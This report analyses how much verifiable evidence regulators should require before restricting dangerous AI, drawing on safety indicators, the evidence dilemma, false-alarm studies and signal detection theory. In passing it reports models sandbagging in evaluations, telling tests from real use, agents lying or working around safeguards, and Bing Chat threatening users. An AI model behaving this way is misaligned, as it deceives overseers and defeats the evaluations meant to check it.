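# The cost of requiring verifiable evidence before acting on dangerous AI

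## What is a verifiability requirement, and why does hard evidence of danger come late?

A verifiability requirement is a rule that any restriction on a technology must be justified by evidence that outsiders can check. Suppose a regulator must decide whether to hold back an artificial intelligence (AI) system due for release next month. Each of the developer's models has been better than the last at finding security flaws in software, and several experts warn that the new one could break into a hospital's network without human help. No second laboratory has repeated a test that shows this, and no hospital has suffered such an attack. Under a verifiability requirement, the regulator must allow the release. Without one, the regulator may hold the system back because of the trend and the experts' judgement, but might later find that it was harmless.

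Calls for such rules are often made under the name "evidence-based AI policy", which *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes as holding regulation to a high evidentiary standard. Actual rules are usually less absolute than the one in the example. The White House's *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, an executive order of May 2025, leans towards a verifiability requirement for all US federal agencies. Their science must be reproducible and falsifiable, and they should rely on "overly precautionary" assumptions only where the law requires it or the matter calls for it. But agencies must also weigh the whole body of evidence by its quality and relevance, which leaves room for judgement, and the order covers national security work only where the head of the agency decides it should.

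The evidentiary threshold is the strength of evidence needed to trigger a given response, which is easy to confuse with the size of the danger. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that a draft bill the AI company Anthropic put to US lawmakers in 2026 would let the government block a model that imminently risks killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. These criteria set how severe and imminent the danger must be, and how strong the government's evidence of it must be is a separate choice.

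### Two distinctions that are easy to run together

Economists who study lending sort information into hard and soft. In *Information*, Liberti and Petersen (2019) describe hard information as quantitative, easy to store and possible to pass on impersonally, with content that does not depend on who collected it. For disputes about danger, this report defines hard evidence slightly differently, as evidence that people with different prior beliefs can check and accept, such as a replicated experiment or a documented injury. Soft evidence, such as an expert's warning or a trend line extended into next year, is also informative but depends on judgement. Numbers alone do not make evidence hard. If 40 per cent of a laboratory's staff (an invented figure) said in a survey that their newest model was unsafe, anyone could check the count, but it would still be a tally of opinions.

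According to the blog essay *What Info Is Verifiable?*, people tend to treat information as verifiable when they can ask many sources and all of them confidently give the same answer. The essay also notes that sources sometimes coordinate on the answer somebody wants to hear, so their agreement is good evidence only to the extent that they are independent. A developer's internal test may be careful and exact, but it is still soft evidence to people outside the company until one of them can repeat it.

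Indicators also differ in timing. A leading indicator changes before the danger it points to, and a lagging indicator changes only once the danger or the harm is present. Both terms are familiar in industrial safety. *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, urged chemical firms to rely less on records of failure, because finding a weakness through a major accident is "too late and too costly".

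The sociologist Andrew Hopkins found that safety experts themselves had confused the kind of hazard being measured with the timing of the measure. In *Thinking about process safety indicators*, Hopkins (2009) examined the Baker report, the inquiry that followed an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. In one passage, the inquiry panel blamed BP for watching lagging indicators, such as injuries that kept staff off work. Hopkins replied that BP's mistake was tracking the wrong kind of hazard. Those injuries come mostly from falls and vehicle accidents, so they reveal little about the risk of an explosion, early or late. He used a two-by-two table to separate hazard from timing.

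Both hard and soft evidence can come before or after harm occurs. The share of a plant's safety-critical alarms that fail scheduled tests is hard leading evidence, because any competent inspector can repeat the tests and they can reveal a problem before an accident. Soft lagging evidence includes current estimates of how far scams and blackmail using AI-generated content have spread. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research that over 100 experts helped to prepare, found that these crimes are well documented but that systematic data on their frequency and severity remain limited. Such estimates therefore describe harm that has already happened but rely largely on judgement. The more familiar combinations are hard lagging evidence, such as a death toll, and soft leading evidence, such as an odd event that worries an experienced operator.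 Hopkins argues, for example, that the company running the Longford gas plant in Australia should have treated an unusual drop in temperature before the explosion there as a warning.

Whether a measure leads or lags also depends on the event it is measured against. Hopkins shows that the HSE guide counts an alarm that fails in testing as a leading indicator in one place and a lagging one in another, a confusion that naming the event resolves. For example, a test in which a model writes working attack code is a lagging indicator of the capability but a leading indicator of the first attack.

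Hopkins also notes that the rate of harmful events is a good guide to safety where those events are common. Where years can pass without one, there is no meaningful rate, and a single event does not prove that safety is getting worse, so one has to count more frequent precursors instead. Among AI harms, fraud with cloned voices may be common enough to count, but AI-assisted epidemics are not, and a regulator who waits for statistics on them will have none until the first one happens.

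### The chain of delay

If hard leading evidence is possible, a regulator could in principle demand proof and still act in time. But somebody has to produce that proof, and each step takes a while.

The chain starts on the day the capability exists, though people may not notice it then. Bengio and colleagues write that developers cannot always predict what a new model will be able to do, and that improvements increasingly come from techniques developers apply after a model's initial training, including letting it use more computing power on each answer. A model that passed its first tests may therefore gain a dangerous skill later.

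Next, someone must get the model to display the capability. This can fail because no tester thought of the right task, or because the model performs below its ability during the test. Researchers call this underperformance sandbagging and have observed it in experiments. Models have also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

The next step is measurement, usually by a capability evaluation, which tests what an AI system can do, especially in dangerous domains. Evaluators might give a model a set of software flaws to exploit, or questions about a laboratory procedure, and compare its score with that of human experts or with a limit fixed in advance. The results show what the system can do under test conditions, not how it tends to behave when nobody is testing it. Even capability is hard to measure well. Some multiple-choice tests let models reach the right answer by shortcuts,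 and testing for weapons skills may mean prompting a model to carry out part of the dangerous work.

Developers largely decide what evidence about their models is published. They keep much of what they learn private, sometimes for good reasons such as security. The leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use, and outsiders cannot repeat tests on these systems without access to them.

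A verifiability requirement is hard to meet because other people must accept the evidence. Independent groups can rarely afford to rebuild a leading model, since training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers have also questioned whether others can reproduce the results of red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weak points. Even experts who accept the same hard evidence, such as that a model solved 80 per cent of the tasks (again an invented figure), can disagree entirely about whether the model is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world.

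After that, an authority must decide, and the decision must take effect. Major laws typically take years to draft, negotiate and implement, while the best AI systems improve from month to month. Some measures cannot fully take effect if they come late. For example, once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) for anyone to download, it cannot recall the copies.

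The table adds up one such chain. Every number in it is invented, to show the arithmetic.

| Step | Weeks after the previous step | Weeks since the capability existed |
|---|---:|---:|
| The capability exists | 0 | 0 |
| Someone elicits it | 6 | 6 |
| Evaluators measure it | 4 | 10 |
| They publish the result | 5 | 15 |
| Other experts repeat and accept it | 10 | 25 |
| The authority decides | 12 | 37 |
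| The measure takes effect | 8 | 45 |

The detection delay is the time from the start of the danger until the evidence crosses the threshold. If the threshold is acceptance by independent experts, the delay here is 25 weeks, and the response takes another 20. A regulator willing to act on the evaluators' unpublished result could start deciding in week 10 and have the measure in place by week 30. That saves 15 weeks, but the regulator would be acting on a finding that nobody has repeated and that may be wrong. If the regulator prepared its decision in advance, it could instead wait for expert acceptance and still have the measure take effect in week 33.

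In practice, some steps overlap, and a result that alarms people may be accepted within days. A chain can also stop at the second step because nobody looked, and then the first hard evidence is the harm itself. Some harms also take years to show, and more laboratory effort can't shorten a study that has to follow people for that long. For example, little research has followed users of AI companions (chatbots that people talk to as friends or partners) for long enough to detect cumulative effects on how they make decisions.

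A safety framework is an AI company's published policy linking levels of capability or risk to required safeguards, and much of its purpose is to prepare decisions in advance. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. The core is usually a set of "if-then commitments". For example, if tests show that a model can meaningfully help novices make and use a biological or chemical weapon, then the company tightens its security, controls who may use the model and monitors its use. Such a policy shortens the wait between proof and response, but it doesn't cover the weeks before the proof unless the company also agrees to act on weaker evidence.

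### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Reports, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, call the policymaker's side of this problem the "evidence dilemma". Bengio chaired a group of 96 experts for the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025). It attributes the dilemma to the pace and unpredictability of AI progress, which will often leave policymakers weighing benefits and risks without a large body of scientific evidence. Acting early on limited evidence might lead to ineffective or unnecessary measures, but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared, and a sudden leap in capabilities might even make mitigation impossible.

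An unnecessary measure is a false alarm, a precaution against a danger that did not exist. The opposite error is a miss, a real danger that nobody took precautions against in time. An ineffective measure is neither, since the danger may be real but the precaution is the wrong one. Avoiding ineffective measures requires evidence about the safeguards, and more proof of danger does not help.

The second edition, from February 2026, keeps both sides of the dilemma and argues more strongly against acting too early, which can entrench ineffective interventions or do harm. Bengio and colleagues also say more about the dilemma's causes. They attribute it to gaps in scientific understanding and developers' private knowledge, and say that commercial pressure and poor coordination between institutions make it worse, even where evidence is available. A regulator who has proof may therefore still be slow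 to act on it.

Their list of evidence gaps covers both the danger and the remedies. There is too little evidence on how to measure the severity, prevalence and timing of emerging risks, and on how these vary between regions, with Asia, Africa and Latin America among the least studied. Researchers also do not know how much safeguards reduce risk outside the laboratory, how to get many different companies to adopt them, or how fully companies keep their voluntary commitments. Requiring verified evidence only of the danger would not address these gaps about remedies, even though a government that imposes a safeguard is also relying on it to work.

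The first edition was itself affected by the delay it describes. Its text was finished on 5 December 2024. Before it was published in January 2025, OpenAI announced test results for a model called o3, including a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including Bengio, had until recently thought out of reach. Bengio added a note asking readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the text was finished. By October, Bengio (2025) had concluded in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, the first of a series of shorter updates, that a yearly publication could not keep pace with a field where significant changes can take months and sometimes weeks.

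Policy advisers have taken up the dilemma in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which quotes it and builds on the international assessment in its own attempt at "evidence-based AI policy". The international reports deliberately recommend no specific policies, but the first edition mentions early warning systems and risk management frameworks that may ease the problem. Some of these trigger safeguards when new evidence of risk appears, while others require the developer to provide evidence of safety before release. The first kind puts the burden of proof on the party claiming danger and the second on the party claiming safety, and that party loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

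Bengio's list of questions on which researchers broadly agree that progress would help includes what risk thresholds would be sensible for triggering mitigations. There is no reason to expect a single answer, so the practical question is how much proof each kind of precaution should need. If a worry proves unfounded, a company asked to run one more test will lose only a few days. Keeping a useful system off the market for a year is a much greater loss, but releasing a dangerous one may be impossible to undo.

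## Why insist on hard evidence, and what does the insistence leave out?

When a government restricts a technology, people lose something and can reasonably ask why. Hard evidence gives them a reason they can check, so they don't have to take an unexplained forecast on trust. The Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a liberal democracy should not restrict freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people dispute. Their example is a limit on the open release of AI models. Companies and members of the public who benefit from open models would have to give something up now because of a harm that may never come.

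### The case for a strict standard

They criticize one kind of soft evidence, estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. One way to defend such an estimate is to count similar past events, as a car insurer counts accidents among drivers in the same city. Extinction caused by AI has no precedent, and the substitutes people have tried, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, reveal little about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Another way is to calculate the probability from a theory. Scientists can do this for large asteroid impacts because they have observed thousands of small ones and can work out how the frequency falls as the size rises. AI risk depends on technical progress and politics, and nobody has a comparable theory of those.

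Without hard evidence, people have to rely on judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and forecasters with strong records spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median forecaster at 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 per cent or more, at least 100 times what the least worried quarter of forecasters said.

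Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record, however good, cannot reveal a habit of exaggerating small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. The two disagree only about very rare events, and only slightly, so luck affects their scores far more than the disagreement does. If ε is the 1 per cent floor, their average scores under a common scoring rule differ by an amount of order ε². The random error in an average over N forecasts shrinks only as 1/√N, so telling the two apart takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million.

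This figure assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, most of them about everyday events. Suppose instead that both answer the same 1,000 questions, about events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between zero and 1 per cent. About five of the events will happen, but the second forecaster's answers imply that ten will, so the scores will usually reveal the exaggeration. People can therefore test for this bias if they collect enough questions about rare events that can be settled quickly. They can't test whether skill at predicting those events carries over to AI, so the lack of precedents is the more serious objection.

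Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict AI. They look for reasons why forecasts of extinction risk might be too high, such as that people who already fear AI tend to take up forecasting it, but don't discuss why forecasts might be too low. They also predict that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. As a reader commented under their essay, uncertainty should count against that prediction too. They advise governments to choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the same reader asked whether the policies shouldn't also do some good if the risk is high.

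A mistaken rule can also be hard to undo. In *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (2026), a chartered engineer who writes as prof serious worries that fears will become fixed constraints before anyone understands how the harm would come about or how large it would be. Engineers then design systems around the constraint, and those designs remain even if the rule is repealed. Some rules also prevent the experiments that could show whether they are needed. Established firms may benefit if such rules make it harder for newcomers to raise money. A strict standard of evidence gives some protection against this, because a firm can easily exaggerate a danger but will struggle to produce a false result that a hostile laboratory can repeat.

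prof serious does not ask for victims before anyone acts. Evidence from tests and near misses should be enough, the engineer writes, provided that the authorities have the expertise to interpret it and the power to respond quickly. This amounts to a demand for hard leading evidence. It works for dangers that produce near misses, and for tests that measure the right thing.

### What the demand filters out

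Casper and colleagues object that the available evidence is a skewed sample of the dangers, so a regulator who relies on it alone will systematically neglect some of them. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. Some harms are also harder to measure. Researchers can easily spot a language model making hostile statements about a group of people, and developers can train it to stop, but the model may still link the group with unflattering words in ways that are harder to detect. New dangers have no record at all. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it in 1986, and those successes helped persuade engineers to neglect safety warnings.

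The paper also accuses industries of calling for more evidence in order to delay regulation. It sets three quotations side by side and invites the reader to guess who said what. One is from a cancer doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 not to act on tobacco without reasonably positive evidence. In another, from 1990, the physicist Fred Singer called climate science too uncertain to justify drastic action. The third is from a 2024 letter by members of Congress opposing a California AI safety bill.

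The quotations sound alike, but someone who was right to ask for more evidence would sound the same. Tobacco and fossil fuels come to mind because they turned out to be dangerous. To learn whether asking for proof is a sign of bad faith, one would also need to look at cases where an industry asked for proof and its product was harmless.

The two precedents also differ from each other. Hard evidence against cigarettes existed by 1965, since the US Surgeon General had concluded a year earlier that smoking causes lung cancer. The doctor was asking Congress to ignore a standard of proof that the evidence had arguably met. This is a good argument for fixing evidentiary thresholds in advance, so that nobody can raise them as the evidence comes in, but not for acting on soft evidence. Climate change is a closer match for AI. In 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had only just produced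 its first assessment, and supporters of emission cuts wanted governments to act on projections of future harm. But those projections rested on well-understood physics, and forecasts of AI catastrophe have no comparable theory behind them.

Interests are also more complicated in AI than they were in tobacco. Cigarette companies stood to lose from almost any restriction, so they had an incentive to deny the danger. Some AI companies warn of the dangers themselves, and might gain from rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Self-interest may therefore motivate a warning as easily as a denial.

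Casper and colleagues end by quoting S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who helped run its campaign of denial and later broke with the company. Green called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". That is true only where the burden of proof falls on those who claim that something is dangerous. Makers of new medicines, for example, must prove that their products are safe, so the demand for proof delays the sale of a medicine instead of restrictions on it.

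The paper's most pointed charge concerns a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen others, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. Five of the seventeen had company ties that the article did not list, among them Meta's vice-president of AI research. The group later added a note that some affiliations were missing, and several members have since listed such ties in print. The ties are a reason to read the article with care, but they do not refute it. Bommasani's group asks for a high evidentiary standard only where policy is "highly committal". Casper and colleagues concede that limited scientific understanding can justify postponing rules on what developers may do with their systems, but not rules on documentation and reporting, which cost far less and produce evidence. Both groups would therefore ask for more proof before a ban than before a reporting duty. This leaves open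 what to do about a danger that might justify a ban but for which hard evidence may not arrive in time.

### Science as a court

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, accepts most of the case for strict standards of evidence but thinks they could prove fatal. *Science and speculation* (Cotra, 2026) compares science to a court. A judge makes the jury disregard rumours about where the defendant was, and jurors are not supposed to convict people for looking shifty, even if both are informative. Science also limits which evidence counts, so scientists as a group reach the truth more slowly than an ideal reasoner would, and more slowly than some individuals have. For example, Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much the planet would warm from carbon dioxide produced by human activity, which Cotra reckons was about eighty years before anything like a scientific consensus.

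Arrhenius's estimate was chosen as an example with the hindsight that he was right. Other speculative estimates from 1896 turned out to be wrong and have been forgotten, and a government at the time would have had trouble telling them from his. The example still shows how long agreement can take even when the first person to raise an issue is right.

Waiting for hard evidence lets people reach agreement. They will never settle all their differences over priors, meaning what each believed before seeing the evidence, but they can agree on facts when the evidence is strong enough to outweigh those differences. The rules also save them from having to judge one another's character. Anyone can check whether a researcher published a study's plan in advance and whether another team got the same result, while honesty is much harder to verify.

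For these reasons Cotra has more sympathy with Narayanan and Kapoor's essay than most people who share her fears, although she strongly disagrees with them about the risk. She guesses that policymaking that relied less on science in general would be more likely to produce vaccine bans than careful AI regulation. She makes the same point about courts. Their cautious rules produce some wrong verdicts, but a state without them would have more freedom to punish people who are politically inconvenient, and it probably wouldn't deliver quick and accurate justice.

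She thinks AI may be an exception because it changes faster than scientists can study it. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in a randomised trial that AI tools from early 2025 made open-source programmers slightly slower. When her colleagues there began to study tools from late 2025, the experiment broke down because programmers were so reluctant to work without AI that some dropped out and others changed which tasks they worked on. Their reluctance suggests that the tools had become useful to them, but it is soft evidence. Anyone who accepts only completed trials has only the older result, which suggests the opposite.

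Cotra hopes that scientists can agree about the dangers of AI sooner than they did about tobacco or the climate, even though the evidence will almost certainly be less robust. She does not conclude that governments should act on speculation. People used to argue about whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet and let them run without supervision. All of this has now happened, and there are thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating or working around safeguards to complete a task. Rapid progress also gives researchers more to test and shows sooner whose predictions were right, so it could bring both the danger and scientific agreement sooner.

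However, the essay offers no rule for what to do if the consensus comes too late. Exempting AI from the usual standards would require somebody to decide which subjects deserve an exemption, and anti-vaccine campaigners also believe they face an emergency. A narrower change would keep the strict rules for what counts as established fact but let decision-makers give weaker evidence some weight.

### Excluding a warning or discounting it

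Under a verifiability requirement, the decision-maker entirely ignores warnings based on soft evidence. Discounting a warning instead means giving it the weight it deserves, which may be very little. The usual measure of that weight is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the warning is if the danger is real than if it is not.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that experts raise an alarm in 90 per cent of dangerous cases and 30 per cent of safe ones, a likelihood ratio of 3, and that one case in ten is dangerous. Among 1,000 cases, the 100 dangerous ones produce 90 alarms and the 900 safe ones produce 270, so 90 of the 360 alarms are true. An alarm therefore raises the probability of danger from 10 to 25 per cent.

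If the alarm instead comes from a company that would profit from the restriction, and the company raises it in 80 per cent of safe cases, the ratio falls to 90 divided by 80, or about 1.1. The safe cases now produce 720 false alarms and the dangerous cases still produce 90 true ones, so an alarm raises the probability of danger to only 11 per cent.

| Treatment of the source | Likelihood ratio of an alarm | Probability of danger after an alarm | Probability of danger after silence |
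|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Count the disinterested experts | 3 | 25% | 1.6% |
| Count the interested company | 1.1 | 11% | 5.3% |
| Exclude the source | 1 | 10% | 10% |

Excluding the company's alarm hardly changes the estimate, but excluding the experts' alarm discards a good deal of information. Excluding their silence discards as much, because danger is less likely when people who usually speak up about real dangers say nothing. Soft signals can also be strong evidence in combination. Two independent alarms, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, have a combined ratio of 9, enough to raise the probability of danger from 10 to 50 per cent. If the second group of experts is only repeating the first, its alarm adds nothing.

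The same reasoning applies to people who deny a danger. If a tobacco company would call for more research whether or not cigarettes were harmful, its call is no evidence that they are safe and hardly any evidence that they are harmful.

Nobody knows how often AI experts would raise the alarm about a dangerous system, or how often they would do so about a harmless one. Someone who puts the second figure at 30 per cent and someone who puts it at 80 will reach very different conclusions from the same warning, and neither can prove the other wrong. The figures may also change once alarms start to influence policy, because people who want the policy then have a reason to raise the alarm more often, which moves the ratio between the two figures towards 1. A judge who bars hearsay avoids these problems, since there is no need to work out what each absent speaker stood to gain. But excluding a source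 sets the ratio at exactly 1, which is correct only if the alarm is equally likely in safe and dangerous cases.

### How often were past precautions needless?

If most precautions against uncertain dangers had turned out to be pointless, there would be a good practical reason to ignore soft warnings. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a review by Hansen and Tickner published by the European Environment Agency in 2013, examined precautions that critics had called unnecessary. Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases, most of them from a few publications. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later science gave at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the risk did not exist.

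| Verdict on the alleged false alarm | Cases |
|---|---:|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 |
| Regulators never acted | 11 |
| Critics considered too few of the possible harms | 7 |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 |
| It was a false alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms, all American, were the 1976 vaccination campaign against swine flu, a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin, a long reluctance to allow irradiated food, and a decision to plant extra corn in 1971 in case a crop disease returned in force. Some were reasonable at the time. Saccharin does cause bladder cancer in rats, and when regulators required the warning in 1977, they could not have known that the mechanism appears to be irrelevant to humans.

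Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced, but their figures cannot show that. They examined 88 precautions that critics had called needless and found that the critics were right about four. These 88 included precautions against global warming, the hole in the ozone layer and lung cancer from second-hand smoke. The share of all precautions that were needless could be higher or lower, because the sample leaves out those that nobody disputed and those that proved pointless without anyone writing about them.

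The review's definition of a false alarm also makes false alarms hard to find, because scientists can seldom show that a risk does not exist. The review notes that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. If all 32 unsettled cases involved regulation and proved harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 36, or 41 per cent of the sample. In effect, the review requires proof before it counts a false alarm, so it probably undercounts them, just as a regulator who insists on proof undercounts dangers.

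The definition leaves out alarms that did harm without leading to regulation. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested a link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Larger studies found no link, and health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, so the review classes the case as an alarm that regulators never acted on. But vaccination rates in Britain fell for a time. This is close to the harm that Cotra expects from looser standards, and it happened even though the authorities had not loosened theirs.

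The review rests on Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner's *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), Louis Anthony Cox objected that this study labelled many highly uncertain risks as real. For example, he said, it treated regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values, and statistical associations as proven causes. Such criteria could make even a non-existent risk look real, which might explain why the study found so few false alarms. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently, but they stand by the main finding.

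The review's publisher was not neutral either. Another chapter in the same volume, the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, criticises scientists who wait for very strong evidence before accepting that something causes harm. It defends the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for failing to act against a serious threat. By contrast, Lofstedt (2014), in *The precautionary principle in the EU*, argues that regulators and judges misinterpret the principle and should base its use more firmly on evidence. His cases include European court judgments and a Swedish ban on the chemical bisphenol A.

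A sample that did not start from critics' complaints gives a much higher rate of false alarms. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University re-examined 31 health warnings that caused public controversy between 1948 and 1971. An earlier researcher had compiled the list by 1977, when it was still unclear whether many of the warnings were true. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book, 18 proved valid and 13 (42 per cent) did not. The list includes only controversial warnings, and regulators may not have acted on all of them.

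Mazur also found that warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were right more often than those from government officials or campaign groups. A decision-maker who discounted warnings from other sources would sometimes be wrong, as with Rachel Carson, who worked outside any such institution when her book *Silent Spring* raised the alarm about the pesticide DDT. The amount of publicity a warning received did not predict whether it was right, and warnings that journalists or their sources had hyped were as likely to be valid as the rest.

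## How strong must a warning be before acting on it is worth the cost?

Acting on a warning that is probably wrong can still be sensible if the precaution is cheap and the harm it would prevent is large. Suppose a precaution costs C and, if the danger is real, averts a share e of a loss L. If the probability of danger is p, the precaution averts an expected loss of p × eL. It is worth taking when that is more than C, which means when

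p > C/(eL).

Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI developer can delay a release for security checks at a cost of $1 million. If the model is dangerous, releasing it unchecked will cause $100 million of damage, and the checks will prevent half of that. The developer should run the checks if the probability of danger is above 2 per cent, which is the $1 million cost divided by the $50 million of damage prevented. If the delay cost $20 million because customers left for a rival, the threshold would be 40 per cent.

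A rule that demands 95 per cent certainty is right only if C/(eL) equals 0.95, so that the harm averted is about 1.05 times the cost of averting it. Under such a rule, a regulator who was 90 per cent sure of the danger would have to reject the $1 million checks, even though they would avert an expected loss of $45 million. The record of past warnings might by itself justify considerable precaution. On Allan Mazur's list, 18 of 31 warnings proved valid. If new warnings were right as often, a precaution would be worth taking whenever the harm it averted was more than 1.7 times its cost. But a valid warning can still exaggerate the size of the harm, and AI warnings may have a worse record.

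The formula counts a lost dollar the same whoever loses it, and leaves out people's willingness to pay extra to avoid a disaster, as they do when they buy insurance. It also treats the choice as now or never, although a decision-maker can often wait for better evidence.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

A decision-maker usually has to infer the probability of danger from evidence such as a test score, and signal detection theory explains how. Engineers developed it in the 1950s to pick out electronic signals from noise, and the psychologists David Green and John Swets wrote a standard textbook on it in 1966.

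*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates the theory with glaucoma, which tends to raise pressure in the eye. In its made-up figures, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. A doctor who treats every eye above a cutoff will treat some diseased eyes (hits) and some healthy ones (false alarms), and will leave the diseased eyes below it untreated (misses). Lowering the cutoff produces more hits but also more false alarms.

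Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible cutoff gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the doctor treats nobody, to the top right, where the doctor treats everybody. If the evidence is worthless, the curve is a straight diagonal line. The better the evidence, the further the curve bulges towards the top left corner, where the hit rate is 100% and there are no false alarms.

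The best point on the curve follows from the simple rule. Let p now stand for the base rate, meaning how often the danger is present before anyone looks at the evidence. To find the odds of danger after seeing the evidence, one multiplies the original odds, p/(1 − p), by the likelihood ratio. A probability of C/(eL) is the same as odds of C/(eL − C), so the precaution is worth taking when

likelihood ratio > [(1 − p)/p] × [C/(eL − C)].

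This holds if eL is greater than C. Otherwise, the precaution is never worth its cost. Swets and colleagues give a more general formula, which Peterson, Birdsall and Fox derived in 1954. It allows a separate cost or benefit for each kind of right and wrong decision.

Suppose that 5 per cent of new models are dangerous and that a test gives each model a score. The scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 0 for harmless models and 1 for dangerous ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. A score is weak evidence, because a randomly chosen dangerous model would score higher than a randomly chosen harmless one only 76 per cent of the time.

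If each check costs $1 million, the best cutoff is a likelihood ratio of 19 × 1/49, or about 0.39. The developer should therefore check even some models whose scores are mild evidence of safety. The table compares this cutoff with other policies.

| Policy | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models checked | Average cost per model, $1 million checks | Average cost per model, $20 million checks |
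|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Check every model | 100% | 100% | $3.50m | $22.50m |
| Best cutoff for $1 million checks | 93% | 67% | $3.37m | $16.39m |
| Allow 1% false alarms | 9% | 1% | $4.78m | $5.05m |
| Best cutoff for $20 million checks | 2% | 0.1% | $4.95m | $4.99m |
| Check no model | 0% | 0% | $5.00m | $5.00m |

Of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous. When checks are cheap, the best cutoff catches 46 of them, but the developer also checks 639 harmless models, so 93 per cent of the alarms are false. A stricter cutoff that flags only 1 per cent of harmless models, or about 10, raises far fewer false alarms but misses 45 of the 50 dangerous ones. It saves about $670 million on checks and adds about $2.1 billion in damage, so the number of false alarms is a poor way to judge the policy.

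Requiring 95 per cent certainty is much stricter than even this strict policy. A model whose score just reaches the 1 per cent cutoff has about a 25 per cent chance of being dangerous. Fewer than one dangerous model in ten million would have a score extreme enough to reach 95 per cent, so requiring near certainty when only weak evidence is available effectively means never acting.

In this example, checking every model also leads to smaller losses than the strict policy. The base rate of 5 per cent is above the threshold of 2 per cent, so the developer should check any model it knows nothing else about. The evidence is useful mainly for deciding which models don't need checking, and the burden of proof is on whoever says a model is safe.

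If the checks cost $20 million, the burden of proof shifts to whoever says a model is dangerous. The best cutoff rises to a likelihood ratio of 12.7, and the strict standard becomes right. Even allowing 1 per cent false alarms is slightly too lenient, because it costs more than checking nothing. The best policy catches only 2 per cent of the dangerous models and saves less than $10,000 per model compared with doing nothing, because the test rarely gives strong enough evidence to justify such an expensive precaution. A single standard of evidence for all restrictions would therefore be wrong for at least one of these two cases, although the danger is the same in both.

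### How common is the danger?

The best cutoff, and so the right standard of proof, also depends heavily on the base rate, even when the evidence and the stakes stay the same. *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel, 2019) shows this for tuberculosis, assuming that missing a case is 400 times as bad as a false alarm and that the test separates sick from healthy people no better than the one in the table. In the United States, with an assumed base rate of 1 in 2,000, the best cutoff finds only 14 per cent of cases and gives false alarms to 1.6 per cent of healthy people. In Lusaka province in Zambia, where about 1 person in 115 had the disease, it finds 96 per cent of cases and gives false alarms to 78 per cent of healthy people.

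Where real dangers are rare, there is a good argument for strict standards. Many scientific fields accept a result only if it would appear less than 5 per cent of the time when there was no real effect. This limits false alarms to 5 per cent of the cases where there is no effect, but it does not mean that a result that passes is 95 per cent likely to be true. Some philosophers have called the limit too strict where a miss would be much worse than a false alarm. Kaivanto and Steel reply that this also depends on the base rate, which is the share of suspected effects that are real. Suppose a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and the test's bell curves for real and absent effects are two standard deviations apart. Their method then implies that the 5 per cent limit is right when the base rate is just under 3 per cent, and that the limit should be even stricter when the base rate is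 lower.

The base rate of dangerous AI models is unknown, but it must vary with the type of danger and the models examined. Someone screening every product that contains AI should probably demand stronger evidence than someone examining only the few most capable new systems. Choosing which systems to examine therefore already uses soft evidence, because it relies on a judgement about where danger is likely.

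### Better evidence instead of a stricter standard

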